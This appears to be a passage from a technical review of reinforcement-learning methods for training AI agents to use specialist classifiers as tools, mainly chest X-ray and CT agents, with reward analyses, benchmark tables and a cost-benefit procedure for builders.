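*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)) / std(*R*₁, …, *R*_G),

where *G* is the number of attempts and std is their standard deviation.

5. The update makes the words of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

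In TEA-CXA, an attempt earns 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correctly formatted tool calls and 0.1 for a correctly marked answer. If its two tools disagree about an X-ray and three of four attempts follow the wrong one, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2. Subtracting the mean (0.45) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the three wrong attempts an advantage of −0.58 and the right one +1.73.

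If all four attempts had followed the same tool, their rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the case. Huai and colleagues therefore instruct the model to pick a tool at random when the tools' outputs conflict. Without this instruction, it might always follow the tool that writes the longer explanation.

The record of each attempt also contains the text the tools returned. Both teams leave this text out of the update because the model did not write it. Including it would train the model to imitate a classifier's output, when the aim is to improve its decisions about that output. The update also stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion (20% in CSRL), and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy.

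Every token the model writes in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when an attempt reaches the right answer by luck, training also reinforces its bad reasoning. This error can average out only over many cases.

### Two question-answering models as tools

TEA-CXA's tools are MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, medical models that take an X-ray and a question and return an answer in words. Its backbone is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model. Huai and colleagues split 618 multiple-choice questions from three sources into three parts. They trained a version of the agent on each pair of parts, about 412 questions, and tested it on the remaining part.

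For the untrained comparison, Li and colleagues used MedRAX's method with the same backbone and tools. They say MedRAX's prompt already tells the model to rely on its own visual reasoning, treat the tools as complementary evidence and assess their outputs critically.

| System | Accuracy | Questions right out of 618 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 52.4% | 324 |
| Backbone trained without tools | 62.8% | 388 |
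| MedGemma alone | 66.7% | 412 |
| Lingshu alone | 70.2% | 434 |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.6% | 430 |
| Trained agent with both tools | 73.8% | 456 |

The untrained agent did slightly worse than if it had copied Lingshu's answers. The trained agent got 26 more questions right than the untrained one and 22 more than Lingshu.

A lead of 26 questions is significant at the 5% level by McNemar's test if fewer than about 176 questions were answered correctly by only one of the two agents. That is likely, because both agents use the same two tools. The lead of 22 over Lingshu is significant if there were fewer than about 126 such questions, which is less certain. Huai and colleagues report neither these counts nor repeated training runs.

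The original MedRAX, with GPT-4o and older tools, scored 61.6% on the same questions, so replacing its backbone and tools added about 8 points, and the training added about 4.

### Choosing between tools that disagree

Huai and colleagues also looked only at questions where the tools disagreed and one of them was right. The trained agent chose the right tool in 63.8% of these cases and the untrained one in 57.5%. The published percentages fit 174 questions, divided as follows:

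| Source | Questions | Lingshu right | MedGemma right | Untrained agent right | Trained agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-Restruct | 26 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| SLAKE | 29 | 23 | 6 | 22 | 26 |
| OpenI | 119 | 59 | 60 | 66 | 67 |
| All | 174 | 98 | 76 | 99 or 100 | 111 |

The two agents' scores therefore differ by only 11 or 12 of the 174 questions. A lead of 11 would be significant only if the agents were both right or both wrong on at least 143 questions, which is unlikely for two agents that choose differently. Almost all of the gain came from the two smaller sources, where Lingshu was the better tool. On OpenI, where the tools were equally good, training added one right choice.

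A simple rule of following Lingshu on Rad-Restruct and SLAKE, and the untrained agent on OpenI, would have given 105 right choices. The trained agent made 111, which suggests that it learned finer distinctions than which tool suits which source, but a difference of six questions is weak evidence.

Lingshu answered 434 questions correctly and MedGemma 412, for a total of 846. Exactly one tool was right on each of the 174 disputed questions, so both were right on (846 − 174) / 2 = 336. A perfect chooser, which always picked the correct tool on disputed questions, would therefore have scored 510, or 82.5%. That is 76 more correct answers than Lingshu, while the trained agent had 22 more. Better choices between the tools account for 13 of those 22. To gain the other nine, the agent must have correctly answered at least nine questions that both tools got wrong.

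In one of Huai and colleagues' examples, Lingshu gave a detailed analysis with the wrong answer, and MedGemma gave the right answer without any analysis. An untrained agent followed Lingshu, while the trained agent followed MedGemma. A fluent explanation can mislead an agent that has no experience with the tool.

### A reward for probabilities

CSRL's agent receives an X-ray and the name of a finding and must return the probability that the finding is present. A reward for a right or wrong answer would ignore the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, so Gan and colleagues use a Brier reward,

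*R* = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the agent's answer and *y* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is not. Suppose the X-ray does show an effusion. An attempt that answers 0.8 earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and one that answers 0.3 earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The reward is zero if no tool returned a valid result, so the agent cannot earn it without calling one.

A second term, the override reward, compares the agent with a majority vote of the tools it called. The agent gains 0.1 if it is right and the majority is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong and the majority is right. A further 0.1 rewards correct formatting. The two answers then earn:

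| Answer | Brier reward | Total if the majority was wrong | Total if the majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The better answer earns 0.55 more in both columns. GRPO uses only differences within a group of attempts, so if all attempts called the same tools, the override reward works as a 0.1 bonus for a right answer, whatever the majority returned. But if two attempts called different tools and gave the same correct answer, the one that consulted a misleading set of tools oddly earns 0.1 more. Gan and colleagues' proof that the override reward lowers the agent's error rate assumes that the majority's error rate doesn't depend on the agent, although the agent chooses which tools vote.

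The Brier reward should also encourage the agent to answer with the true probability, since that earns the most on average. Dividing by the standard deviation can remove this incentive. Suppose a quarter of the patients with a certain pattern of scores have an effusion, and two attempts answer 0.1 and 0.3. The average Brier reward is 0.79 for the answer 0.1 and 0.81 for the answer 0.3, which is closer to the true probability. But with two attempts, the one with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. The answer 0.1 gets the higher reward for the three quarters of patients without an effusion, so its average advantage is +0.5 and training favours it. Groups of 16 attempts with similar answers have the same problem. Gan and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no measure of calibration, so a builder who needs calibrated scores should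 test calibration separately.

### Practising on disputed cases

Many training cases teach an agent little about choosing between tools, because all the tools are right or all are wrong. Gan and colleagues therefore sample disputed cases more often. If a share *n* of the tools is right on a case, they measure the dispute by its entropy,

*H* = −*n* log *n* − (1 − *n*) log(1 − *n*).

With six tools and base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 when all six agree, 0.65 when one differs, 0.92 when two differ and 1 when they split evenly. The sampler picks higher-entropy cases with higher probability and keeps a small share of undisputed cases in each batch to protect calibration. It needs the true labels, so it can be used only in training.

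### Six X-ray models

CSRL also uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its backbone. Its tools are CheXagent, CheXzero, MedKLIP and three classifiers from the library that supplies MedRAX's classifier. Gan and colleagues trained the agent on two large X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They tested it on held-out images from both and on four collections that it had not seen in training. The averages over the six tests were:

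| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 0.729 | 0.257 |
| CheXzero, the best single tool | 0.747 | 0.510 |
| Logistic regression on the tools' scores | 0.716 | 0.506 |
| Best tool for each finding | 0.734 | 0.518 |
| Majority vote, with ties counted as negative | 0.776 | 0.528 |
| Hulu-Med, a 27-billion-parameter medical model without tools | 0.789 | 0.444 |
| Trained agent | 0.822 | 0.578 |

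F1 matters here because an agent can reach high accuracy on rare findings by usually answering no, which is probably how the backbone scored 0.729. The trained agent had the best average accuracy and F1. Its accuracy lead over the majority vote averaged 0.046 but ranged from 0.093 on CheXpert to 0.001 on VinDr-CXR, a collection from outside the training data. On MIMIC-CXR it beat CheXagent alone by only 0.002.

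On held-out images from the two training collections, logistic regression scored 0.784 and 0.791, close to the best tools. On the RSNA pneumonia collection it scored only 0.459, while the trained agent, which had learned from the same two collections, scored 0.772. CheXagent probably explains the drop in logistic regression's score. It was the best tool on both training collections but scored about 0.5 on three of the other four, so a rule that had learned to rely on it would fail there.

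Gan and colleagues ran a second test with questions in ordinary language and three medical models as tools. The trained agent matched the reference answer exactly on 56.4% of questions, compared with 54.5% for the best tool.

### Backbone, data and number of tools

Gan and colleagues retrained the agent with one part changed at a time and tested it on three of the six collections. The last two rows are averages of their published results for the fixed rules on the same three collections.

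| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.778 | 0.558 |
| 3-billion-parameter backbone | 0.745 | 0.544 |
| 2-billion-parameter backbone | 0.723 | 0.529 |
| Half of the training data | 0.769 | 0.544 |
| A tenth of the training data | 0.749 | 0.519 |
| Without oversampling of disputed cases | 0.756 | 0.513 |
| Without the override reward | 0.768 | 0.539 |
| At most one tool per case | 0.703 | 0.524 |
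| At most two tools | 0.712 | 0.527 |
| At most three tools | 0.776 | 0.543 |
| Majority vote of the six tools | 0.716 | 0.507 |
| Best tool for each finding | 0.741 | 0.535 |

Backbone size made a clear difference. With the 2-billion-parameter model, which also comes from a newer model family, the trained agent was less accurate than the rule that picks the best tool for each finding. The amount of training data mattered less. Training on a tenth of the cases preserved most of the accuracy, but F1 fell below the rule's.

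Adding a third tool produced most of the gain from extra tools. Versions with three, four and five tools scored between 0.773 and 0.776, and differences that small could easily be noise from a single training run. A builder who pays for each call could reasonably stop at three tools if they make different mistakes.

Oversampling disputed cases helped more than the override reward did. This fits the arithmetic above, since the override reward is mostly a small bonus for right answers.

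The agent limited to one call per case scored 0.786, 0.816 and 0.507 on the three collections, while CheXagent alone scored 0.786, 0.808 and 0.507. The agent had apparently learned to call CheXagent and copy its answer. That was a good policy for the two collections it trained on. On the third, ChestX-ray14, CheXzero would have scored 0.603, but nothing in training had taught the agent that CheXagent was weak there.

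### The comparison that CSRL lacks

Gan and colleagues' main table includes the backbone without tools, each tool alone and several fixed rules. It has no untrained agent with the same six tools, so the results show that the trained agent beats rules a builder could set up quickly, but not how much of its score comes from training.

Access to tools alone can improve performance substantially. In TEA-CXA, the two tools raised the untrained backbone's score by 17.2 points, and training the agent with them added another 4.2. In *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025), which covers the detection of synthetic and altered images, tools raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 51.4% to 64.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 44.7% to 54.4%, without further training.

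CSRL's prompt, which instructs the model to query several tools, compare their results and use disagreement to judge uncertainty, might also have had some effect without training. An untrained agent with that prompt might have matched the majority vote, or it might have copied the most confident tool output. Running the untrained agent on the same tests would take very little compute compared with the training.

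### Learning to use the tools or learning the task

Training can also improve the backbone's own answers, which makes the tools look more useful than they are. TEA-CXA's backbone gained 10.4 points from training without any tools.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two effects for a simpler tool, which crops and enlarges part of an image. They trained two models with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, and tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points during training. More than 70% of the change in accuracy also appeared without the tool. The rest came mainly from the tool doing less harm, as the trained models less often used it and got wrong a question they could answer without it. They hardly improved at using the tool to solve questions they could not otherwise solve.

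The researchers then inspected a sample of the questions that one model still got wrong. In 82 of 100 failures where the model had not called the tool, it should have. In 99 failures where it had called the tool, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times.

A crop contains only information that was already in the image, whereas a specialist model adds knowledge from its own training data. The tools' share of the gain may therefore be larger with X-ray models than with cropping. Huai and colleagues could easily test this by running the trained TEA-CXA agent with its tools switched off and comparing it with the backbone they trained without tools.

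Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *X-Ragent*, ran a test of this kind on another chest X-ray agent. Its tools enlarge or outline a region of the image and look up what a disease typically looks like, and software measures features such as the width of the heart. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,700 worked examples, then applied GRPO. The average accuracy on three benchmarks was:

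| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, without tools | 64.5% |
| GRPO only | 69.0% |
| Worked examples only | 75.3% |
| Worked examples, then GRPO, with the tools switched off | 77.6% |
| The same model with its tools | 80.7% |

The tools therefore account for 3.1 of the 16.2 points. Worked examples added more points than the reinforcement learning that followed, which added 2.3. But the agent did learn to use tools selectively. On one benchmark, it called an optional tool on 64.9% of the questions the untrained model had got wrong and 43.6% of those the untrained model had got right.

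The reward helped with this. It subtracts a small amount for each call and adds a bonus for reading a measurement consistently, but both apply only when the final answer is correct. Without that condition, a wrong attempt could still earn the bonus, and accuracy on the benchmark that Wang and colleagues kept out of training fell from 71.7% to 69.8%.

That benchmark is MedRAX's set of 2,500 questions, which GPT-4o wrote from 675 published clinical cases. MedRAX scored 63.1% on it without training. But the comparison with MedRAX changes the backbone, tools and training at once, so it cannot show the effect of any one of them. Wang and colleagues list a score of 56.4% for GPT-4o, MedRAX's backbone, on the same questions without tools.

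### CT scans

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent before and after training. The agent writes reports on chest CT scans and has ten tools, one of them a classifier for 18 diseases. It starts from a draft by CT-Chat, a report-writing model, and checks the draft against a radiologist-reviewed list of nine areas.

The untrained agent already had a higher F1 averaged over the 18 diseases than CT-Chat, but on scans from another hospital its F1 pooled over all findings was lower than CT-Chat's. After training, the agent beat CT-Chat on both measures there. On the main test set, it led CT-Chat by 5.8 points on averaged F1 and 5.1 on pooled F1. Training therefore seems to have helped most on unfamiliar data, where a builder might fear that an agent would do worse after learning the quirks of its training set.

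The reward was harder to design than in the X-ray studies. It rewarded report quality, successful calls, variety in the tools used and calls whose output the agent went on to use. A language model also judged whether the agent followed the checklist. Without that judge, the trained agent stopped following the checklist, but using the judge from the start made reports worse because the agent explored less. The final version introduced the judge after 90 of 150 steps. Rewarding variety is also risky because the agent earns the reward whether or not a case needs the calls.

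### Detecting AI-generated images

Detectors for AI-generated images, like the tools for reading X-rays, make different mistakes from one another. A detector that is nearly perfect on one generator's images can do worse than guessing on another's. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, in *FACT*, to use five such detectors and eight simpler measurements of texture, noise and compression.

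The researchers began with GPT-5.1, without training it. GPT-5.1 worked through labelled images with the tools, reviewed its mistakes and revised a written procedure for using them. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved accuracy on a separate batch of images. GPT-5.1 then followed the procedure on more images, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the records. Finally, they trained the smaller model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and penalizing each tool call.

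| System | 3,200 images from many sources | 900 images, the fakes from generators unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote of the detectors | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 asked directly | 87.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with the written procedure | 89.4% | 75.1% |
| Small model after imitation | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| Small model after GRPO | 91.4% | 82.4% |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from the written procedure and imitation training. With GRPO, the model correctly classified only five more of the 900 images from new generators, a difference well within chance. GRPO mainly reduced the cost of tool calls, by 11%. The small model probably outperformed GPT-5.1 because its training records ended with the true label, so it did not learn to copy GPT-5.1's wrong verdicts.

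In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025), the examples used before reinforcement learning also influenced which tools the agent used afterwards. The agent could call tools for object detection, depth estimation, edge detection and zooming. After training, it still favoured object detection and depth estimation because the starting examples used them more. A builder who starts from worked examples should check which tools those examples use.

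### Labels, fixed tools and GPU time

All of these methods need cases with known answers, and training uses them heavily.

| Agent | Backbone parameters | Tools | Training steps | Cases per step | GPUs for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA-CXA | 7 billion | 2 | 100 | 80 | 8 Nvidia H800 |
| CSRL | 7 billion | 6 | about 75 | 256 | 8 Nvidia H200 |
| RadAgent | 14 billion | 10 | 150 | 6 | 8 Nvidia GH200 |

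CSRL makes 16 attempts per case, or about 307,000 in total, each with up to six tool calls per turn. If the classifiers are frozen, a builder can avoid much of this computation by running each one once per image and storing the result. Results can't be stored in advance when the agent writes its own questions to a tool, as in TEA-CXA. Huai and colleagues ran several copies of each tool in parallel and used only two tools, because each added tool markedly increases training time.

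The agent learns how to use the tools it trained with, so if a hospital replaces its fracture classifier, the agent may go on treating the new one like the old. Roschewitz and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest repeating the training whenever the tools change substantially. *EvoGuard* (2026), which describes another agent for detecting AI-generated images, reports that developers can add detectors without retraining. That agent works with profiles of its tools, so it may have learned to use descriptions of their strengths instead of memorising them. It can still go wrong when all of its detectors fail.

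The patients can change as well as the tools, and an agent isn't told about either change. The CSRL version limited to one call kept choosing CheXagent on a collection where that tool was right only half the time.

Running the trained agent also takes more computing power than running a classifier. RadAgent runs on eight GPUs, four of them for its tools. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training the model to predict what each visual tool would return, while the harness gradually stops running the tools until the model works without them. They report better results and faster answers than agents that keep calling tools. It is unclear whether this would work for a specialist model such as a DNA classifier, whose knowledge the backbone would have to learn from the training cases.

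## Deciding whether that training is needed

Training an agent with its own classifiers is expensive and can be worthwhile only for skills the backbone still lacks after its general tool-use training.

### What general training covers

General training now involves many tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks with 1,107 different tools, with about 62 available in an average task. A backbone trained this way has had plenty of practice reading schemas, filling in arguments and recovering from errors. But it can't have learned that one hospital's classifier misses fractures on bedside X-rays, because that information is only in the classifier's results.

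The reward in general training may also ignore what the tool returns. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose and apply tools with GRPO, the algorithm also used in TEA-CXA and CSRL. According to *MATCH* (2026), their reward adds up credit for the right tool name, argument names and argument values. It scores the call, so it doesn't reward the model for questioning the result.

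Deciding whether to call a tool is only partly a general skill. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model trained to imitate worked examples made less than one tool call per attempt at Countdown, a number puzzle. Reinforcement learning raised this to about one call, and accuracy also rose. But practice with a calculator doesn't teach a model whether a specialist such as AstroSage answers better than it does.

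### Transfer to unfamiliar tools

The backbone has never seen a newly attached classifier, so general training helps only if it transfers to new tools. Qian and colleagues say that supervised training, in which a model imitates recordings of successful runs, generalizes poorly to unfamiliar tools.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, using two benchmarks from outside their training data. The TMDB benchmark contains questions that require an online film database, and ToolHop contains questions that require several tools in a chain. Their own method teaches the model to try tools out before solving the task. They trained the model on 1,500 queries with worked solutions from a stronger model, then on 800 more by reinforcement learning.

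| Backbone and training | Film database | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 69.0% | 16.7% |
| Supervised, on a stronger model's successful runs | 65.0% | 27.4% |
| Supervised, on runs found by a tree search | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with Qian and colleagues' reward | 67.0% | 32.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 86.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 79.0% | 38.6% |
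| Qwen3-8B with Gao and colleagues' method | 82.0% | 45.0% |

The comparison gives little support to the idea that reinforcement learning always transfers better. On ToolHop, one kind of supervised training did slightly better than reinforcement learning with Qian and colleagues' reward. On the film questions, neither improved on the untrained backbone. The film scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of 100 questions, so differences of one to four points between them could easily be chance.

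Combining supervised training with reinforcement learning worked better than using either alone. On a third benchmark, closer to the training data, Gao and colleagues' method scored 66.4% with both, 58.5% without the supervised stage, and 59.7% without the reinforcement learning.

The method also helped a better backbone less, adding 20.7 points to Qwen2.5-7B's ToolHop score but only 6.4 to that of the newer Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored higher on ToolHop without the training than Qwen2.5-7B did with it. For general tool skills, switching to a newer backbone may therefore give much of the same gain with less effort.

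On ToolHop, the biggest improvement was in failed calls, such as calls with the wrong parameters. Trying a classifier on a sample image could similarly show an agent that it had scaled the pixels wrongly. The trial would not show how often the classifier mislabels correctly scaled images, unless the agent also had the true labels.

### Starting from examples in the prompt

Supervised training needs hundreds or thousands of recorded runs, which a builder with a new classifier won't have. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced those runs with three worked examples in the prompt. They ran GRPO with all three examples, then with two, then with none, so that the model had to call the tool without examples.

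With a 3-billion-parameter backbone and a search tool, the prompt-based method answered an average of 40.2% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for a method that began with supervised training. It scored higher on three of the benchmarks and lower on two. With a Python tool, it scored 64.1% and 51.7% on two years of a mathematics competition, while another method with supervised training scored 67.0% and 49.3%. Each year has only 30 problems, so both differences amount to less than one problem.

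When Ye and colleagues added a one-example stage to the schedule, between the two-example and zero-example stages, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark dropped from 75.4% to 20.8%. The model had learned to stop searching too early.

Their reward also includes a penalty of 0.02, out of a possible 1, for never searching. If every attempt at a question is correct but only some of them searched, the penalty makes GRPO favour the ones that did. A builder who copies this reward for a classifier would train the agent to call the classifier even on cases the backbone answers well alone.

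### Training that collapses

Reinforcement learning can also destroy a skill the model already had. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 questions that take several tool calls over several turns. Midway through training, Qwen2.5-1.5B began to output only the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

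They then tested several remedies, two of which interleave reinforcement learning with short rounds of supervised training. One uses correct solutions to questions on which every attempt had failed, and the other adds written comments on what went right and wrong in the attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's average scores on held-out questions from the training benchmark and on a different benchmark with unseen tools. Scores in the first column are not comparable with those in the other two.

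| Training | Training benchmark | Unseen tools, same call format | Unseen tools, new call format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Supervised only | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Interleaved, with correct solutions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Interleaved, with solutions and comments | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

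The model trained only by reinforcement learning scored zero in its usual call format but nearly matched the untrained model in a new one. It could still use tools but could no longer write calls in the format it trained on. Supervised training instead tied the model to the format of its examples.

No trained version beat the untrained model on unseen tools in either format. Training on one set of tools can therefore make an agent worse at using new ones, which matters to builders who expect to add or replace classifiers.

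Supervised training before reinforcement learning did not reliably prevent a drop in performance. Qwen3-1.7B scored 12.5 untrained, 1.5 after reinforcement learning alone and 0 after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Interleaving the training with correct solutions raised its score to 23.3.

These models are tiny by current standards, and 300 questions is a small training set. Collapse also isn't inevitable, since Ye and colleagues trained 3- to 14-billion-parameter models without a supervised stage, and Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Tool-R1* with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Still, a builder can easily guard against collapse by tracking the share of malformed calls during training and keeping earlier copies of the model.

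### Sculptor: a new set of tools

*Sculptor* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the better cases for training on particular tools. Its tools let a model manage its own context by splitting a long text into pieces, summarising or hiding pieces, restoring them, and searching for exact words.

Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading model, first received the tools with only generic instructions. In one benchmark, 46 values each change hundreds of times, and the model must report the latest ones. The sensible approach is to hide the outdated parts of the text. Instead, Claude used the search tool for 90.7% of its calls and reached its limit of 20 calls without removing the old values. With instructions written for that benchmark, it switched to hiding text.

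Tools and tailored instructions together raised scores on a second benchmark, which asks models to link scattered facts. Claude's score rose from 67% to 94%, GPT-4.1's from 48% to 71%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 50% to 58%.

Li and colleagues then trained their own 13-billion-parameter model, M3, which was already good at using tools. They trained it first on Claude's successful runs as worked examples, then with reinforcement learning. The training tasks came from different benchmarks than the test tasks.

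| Test | No tools | Tools, after supervised training | Tools, after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 22.5% | 71.8% | 99.4% |
| Scattered facts | 30.0% | 67.6% | 84.8% |
| Finding one of several identical requests | 46.3% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| Questions about long documents | 33.0% | 29.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions over several Wikipedia articles | 65.2% | 51.2% | 64.6% |
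| Average | 39.4% | 59.8% | 73.8% |

Reinforcement learning added to the gains and recovered most of the performance that supervised training had lost on the last two tests, where the tools help little.

The comparison doesn't include M3 with the tools but without training on them, so it can't show how much of the 34-point gain came from training. Claude's results suggest that good instructions could have supplied part of it. The model can undo anything Sculptor's tools do, and all the tools except the summaries are exact operations on text. The study is therefore good evidence that a capable model may need help to choose well among new tools, but it hardly tests whether training makes a model better at judging tool output that may be wrong.

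### Agents that learned to call and gained little

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, examined Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents trained to write code while answering questions about images. The code can crop or edit the image or do a calculation. They ran each agent both normally and with an instruction not to write code. They also trained a third model on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, but without any tool calls.

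On questions where the agents called a tool, the comparison with the same agent without tools came out as follows:

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

DeepEyesV2's tool calls made as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers correct, and Thyme's net gain was half a point. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives without tools. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. Counting a success by either alternative makes the overlap look somewhat larger than a comparison with one model would.

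Guo and colleagues also replaced the results of DeepEyesV2's calls with an empty placeholder. Whether the agent answered correctly stayed the same on 83% to 94% of questions, depending on the type of task. Much of its behaviour depended on having written a call, regardless of the result. A builder can run the same test on an agent that calls a classifier. If the answers hardly change, the agent isn't using the classifier's results.

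Similarly, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* reports that models which crop and zoom into images often gain little or nothing over answering directly, while using many more tokens. Ma and colleagues trained two models with a cropping tool, then repeated the training without it. Accuracy without tools was almost the same, at 64.4% against 63.6% for one model and 67.8% against 68.1% for the other.

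Their results before training give more support to the idea that practice with a particular tool helps. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training in cropping, scored 48.4% without the tool and 42.2% with it. Qwen3-VL, whose developers had trained it to crop, scored 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it. The two models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

These findings may apply less to classifiers, which add knowledge of their own, unlike a tool that crops an image. The studies of image tools are better read as a warning against assuming that tools caused an agent's good score, since an agent can call its tools fluently and score well after training even though the tools contributed almost nothing.

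### Rewards that teach the wrong habit

Part of the problem is what training rewards. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct answers often skipped its tools and guessed. When it was also rewarded for using tools, it often called them only after writing its answer. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained agents on tasks that included questions about medical images and found that tool use faded away while accuracy rose. Removing all the tools lowered accuracy, but rewarding the agents for calling them brought only marginal gains.

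*ToolVision* (2026) takes a more promising approach. Before reinforcement learning, its developers have the model attempt each question with and without tools, and they reward tool use only where it helped. For a classifier, this would mean rewarding a call when the classifier is right and the backbone alone is wrong.

An agent can also learn to pick a tool for a superficial reason. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) added cues to prompts that were correlated with a particular tool, and agents learned to follow the cues. The effect largely disappeared when cue and task matched less than about 80% of the time. If nearly all the fracture questions in a training set come from one hospital, a trained agent might choose the fracture classifier whenever it sees that hospital's name. Mixing the sources before training is an easy precaution.

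### Training or simply telling the agent

A builder who has measured each tool's accuracy on labelled cases could put the figures in the prompt or use those cases to train the agent. No published study seems to have compared the two approaches directly.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Agents respond weakly to stated reliability, which favours training, but a small amount of standard training did not teach them to resist false tool outputs. In TEA-CXA, a rule that picked the better tool for each source of questions would have achieved about half of the trained agent's gain in choosing between tools, although the rule was set with hindsight.

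A fair test would compare four systems on the same labelled cases: the untrained agent with plain tool descriptions, the same agent with the tools' accuracy figures added, a fixed rule built from those figures, and the trained agent. Until someone runs that test, a builder should try adding the accuracy figures and using the fixed rule before training, because both take hours and training takes days.

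### A procedure for choosing

1. Collect a few hundred labelled cases like the ones the system will see, none of them from the classifier's training data, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run the backbone alone and the classifier alone, and build the best simple rule for combining them.
3. Calculate how far a perfect chooser would beat that rule.
4. Run the untrained agent with the classifier as a dedicated tool, its accuracy record in the description, and an instruction to answer before calling.
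5. Sort the agent's mistakes by cause, and consider training only if many of them are disputed cases that it settled wrongly.

Once the failures are sorted, training often turns out to be unnecessary. If the agent skipped the call, the harness can run the classifier on every case. If the agent prepared the input badly, the tool's code can prepare it instead. If the classifier and the backbone were both wrong, the system needs a better classifier. The agent needs better judgement only when the classifier and the backbone disagree and the agent has evidence that could settle the case, such as a patient's notes.

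| | Fixed pipeline | Untrained agent | Agent trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | a few hundred | a few hundred, mainly for testing | several hundred to several thousand, plus a large test set |
| Classifier replaced | at any rate, if someone refits the rule | often | rarely |
| Reachable gain over the simple rule | small | small, but requests vary or need several steps | several points, on evidence a rule can't read |
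| Cost of errors | high or very unequal | low, or a person checks the answers | moderate, over a large number of cases |

Routers and gates could recover at most about a third of the gain a perfect chooser would bring, and TEA-CXA's trained agent recovered 29%. If a perfect chooser would add 10 points, a builder should expect training to add one to three.

Such a small gain is also hard to verify. Confirming a 1-point gain takes about 6,300 test cases by Kotawala's formula, even if the two systems differ on only 8% of them. A builder with fewer labelled cases could pay for training and be unable to tell whether it had worked.

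The training cases are in addition to these. TEA-CXA used about 412 questions and Tool-R1 about 1,300, but some cases are more useful than others. Zhang and colleagues had their untrained model attempt each question ten times and kept only those it got right between 20% and 80% of the time, because a model learns little from very easy or very hard questions. Similarly, if the classifier and the backbone disagree on 30% of cases, the agent can learn which to follow from only about 300 of every 1,000 labelled cases.

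Replacement multiplies the cost. Suppose the system handles *N* cases a year, training adds a gain *g* over the best fixed rule, an avoided error saves *c*, and each round of training costs *T*. With *k* rounds a year, training is worth

*N* · *g* · *c* − *k* · *T*

a year. With made-up figures of 100,000 cases, a gain of 2 points, $10 per error and $15,000 per round, training earns $5,000 a year if the builder does it once and loses $10,000 if the classifier changes and the builder has to do it twice. The labels themselves are reusable, since the builder can run the new classifier on the old cases.

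Skipping the retraining is risky. *Toolcompass* (2026) found that GRPO leads a model to group tool calls more by domain, such as the application they belong to, than by what the tools do. An agent could therefore treat a new X-ray classifier like the old one just because both are for X-rays.

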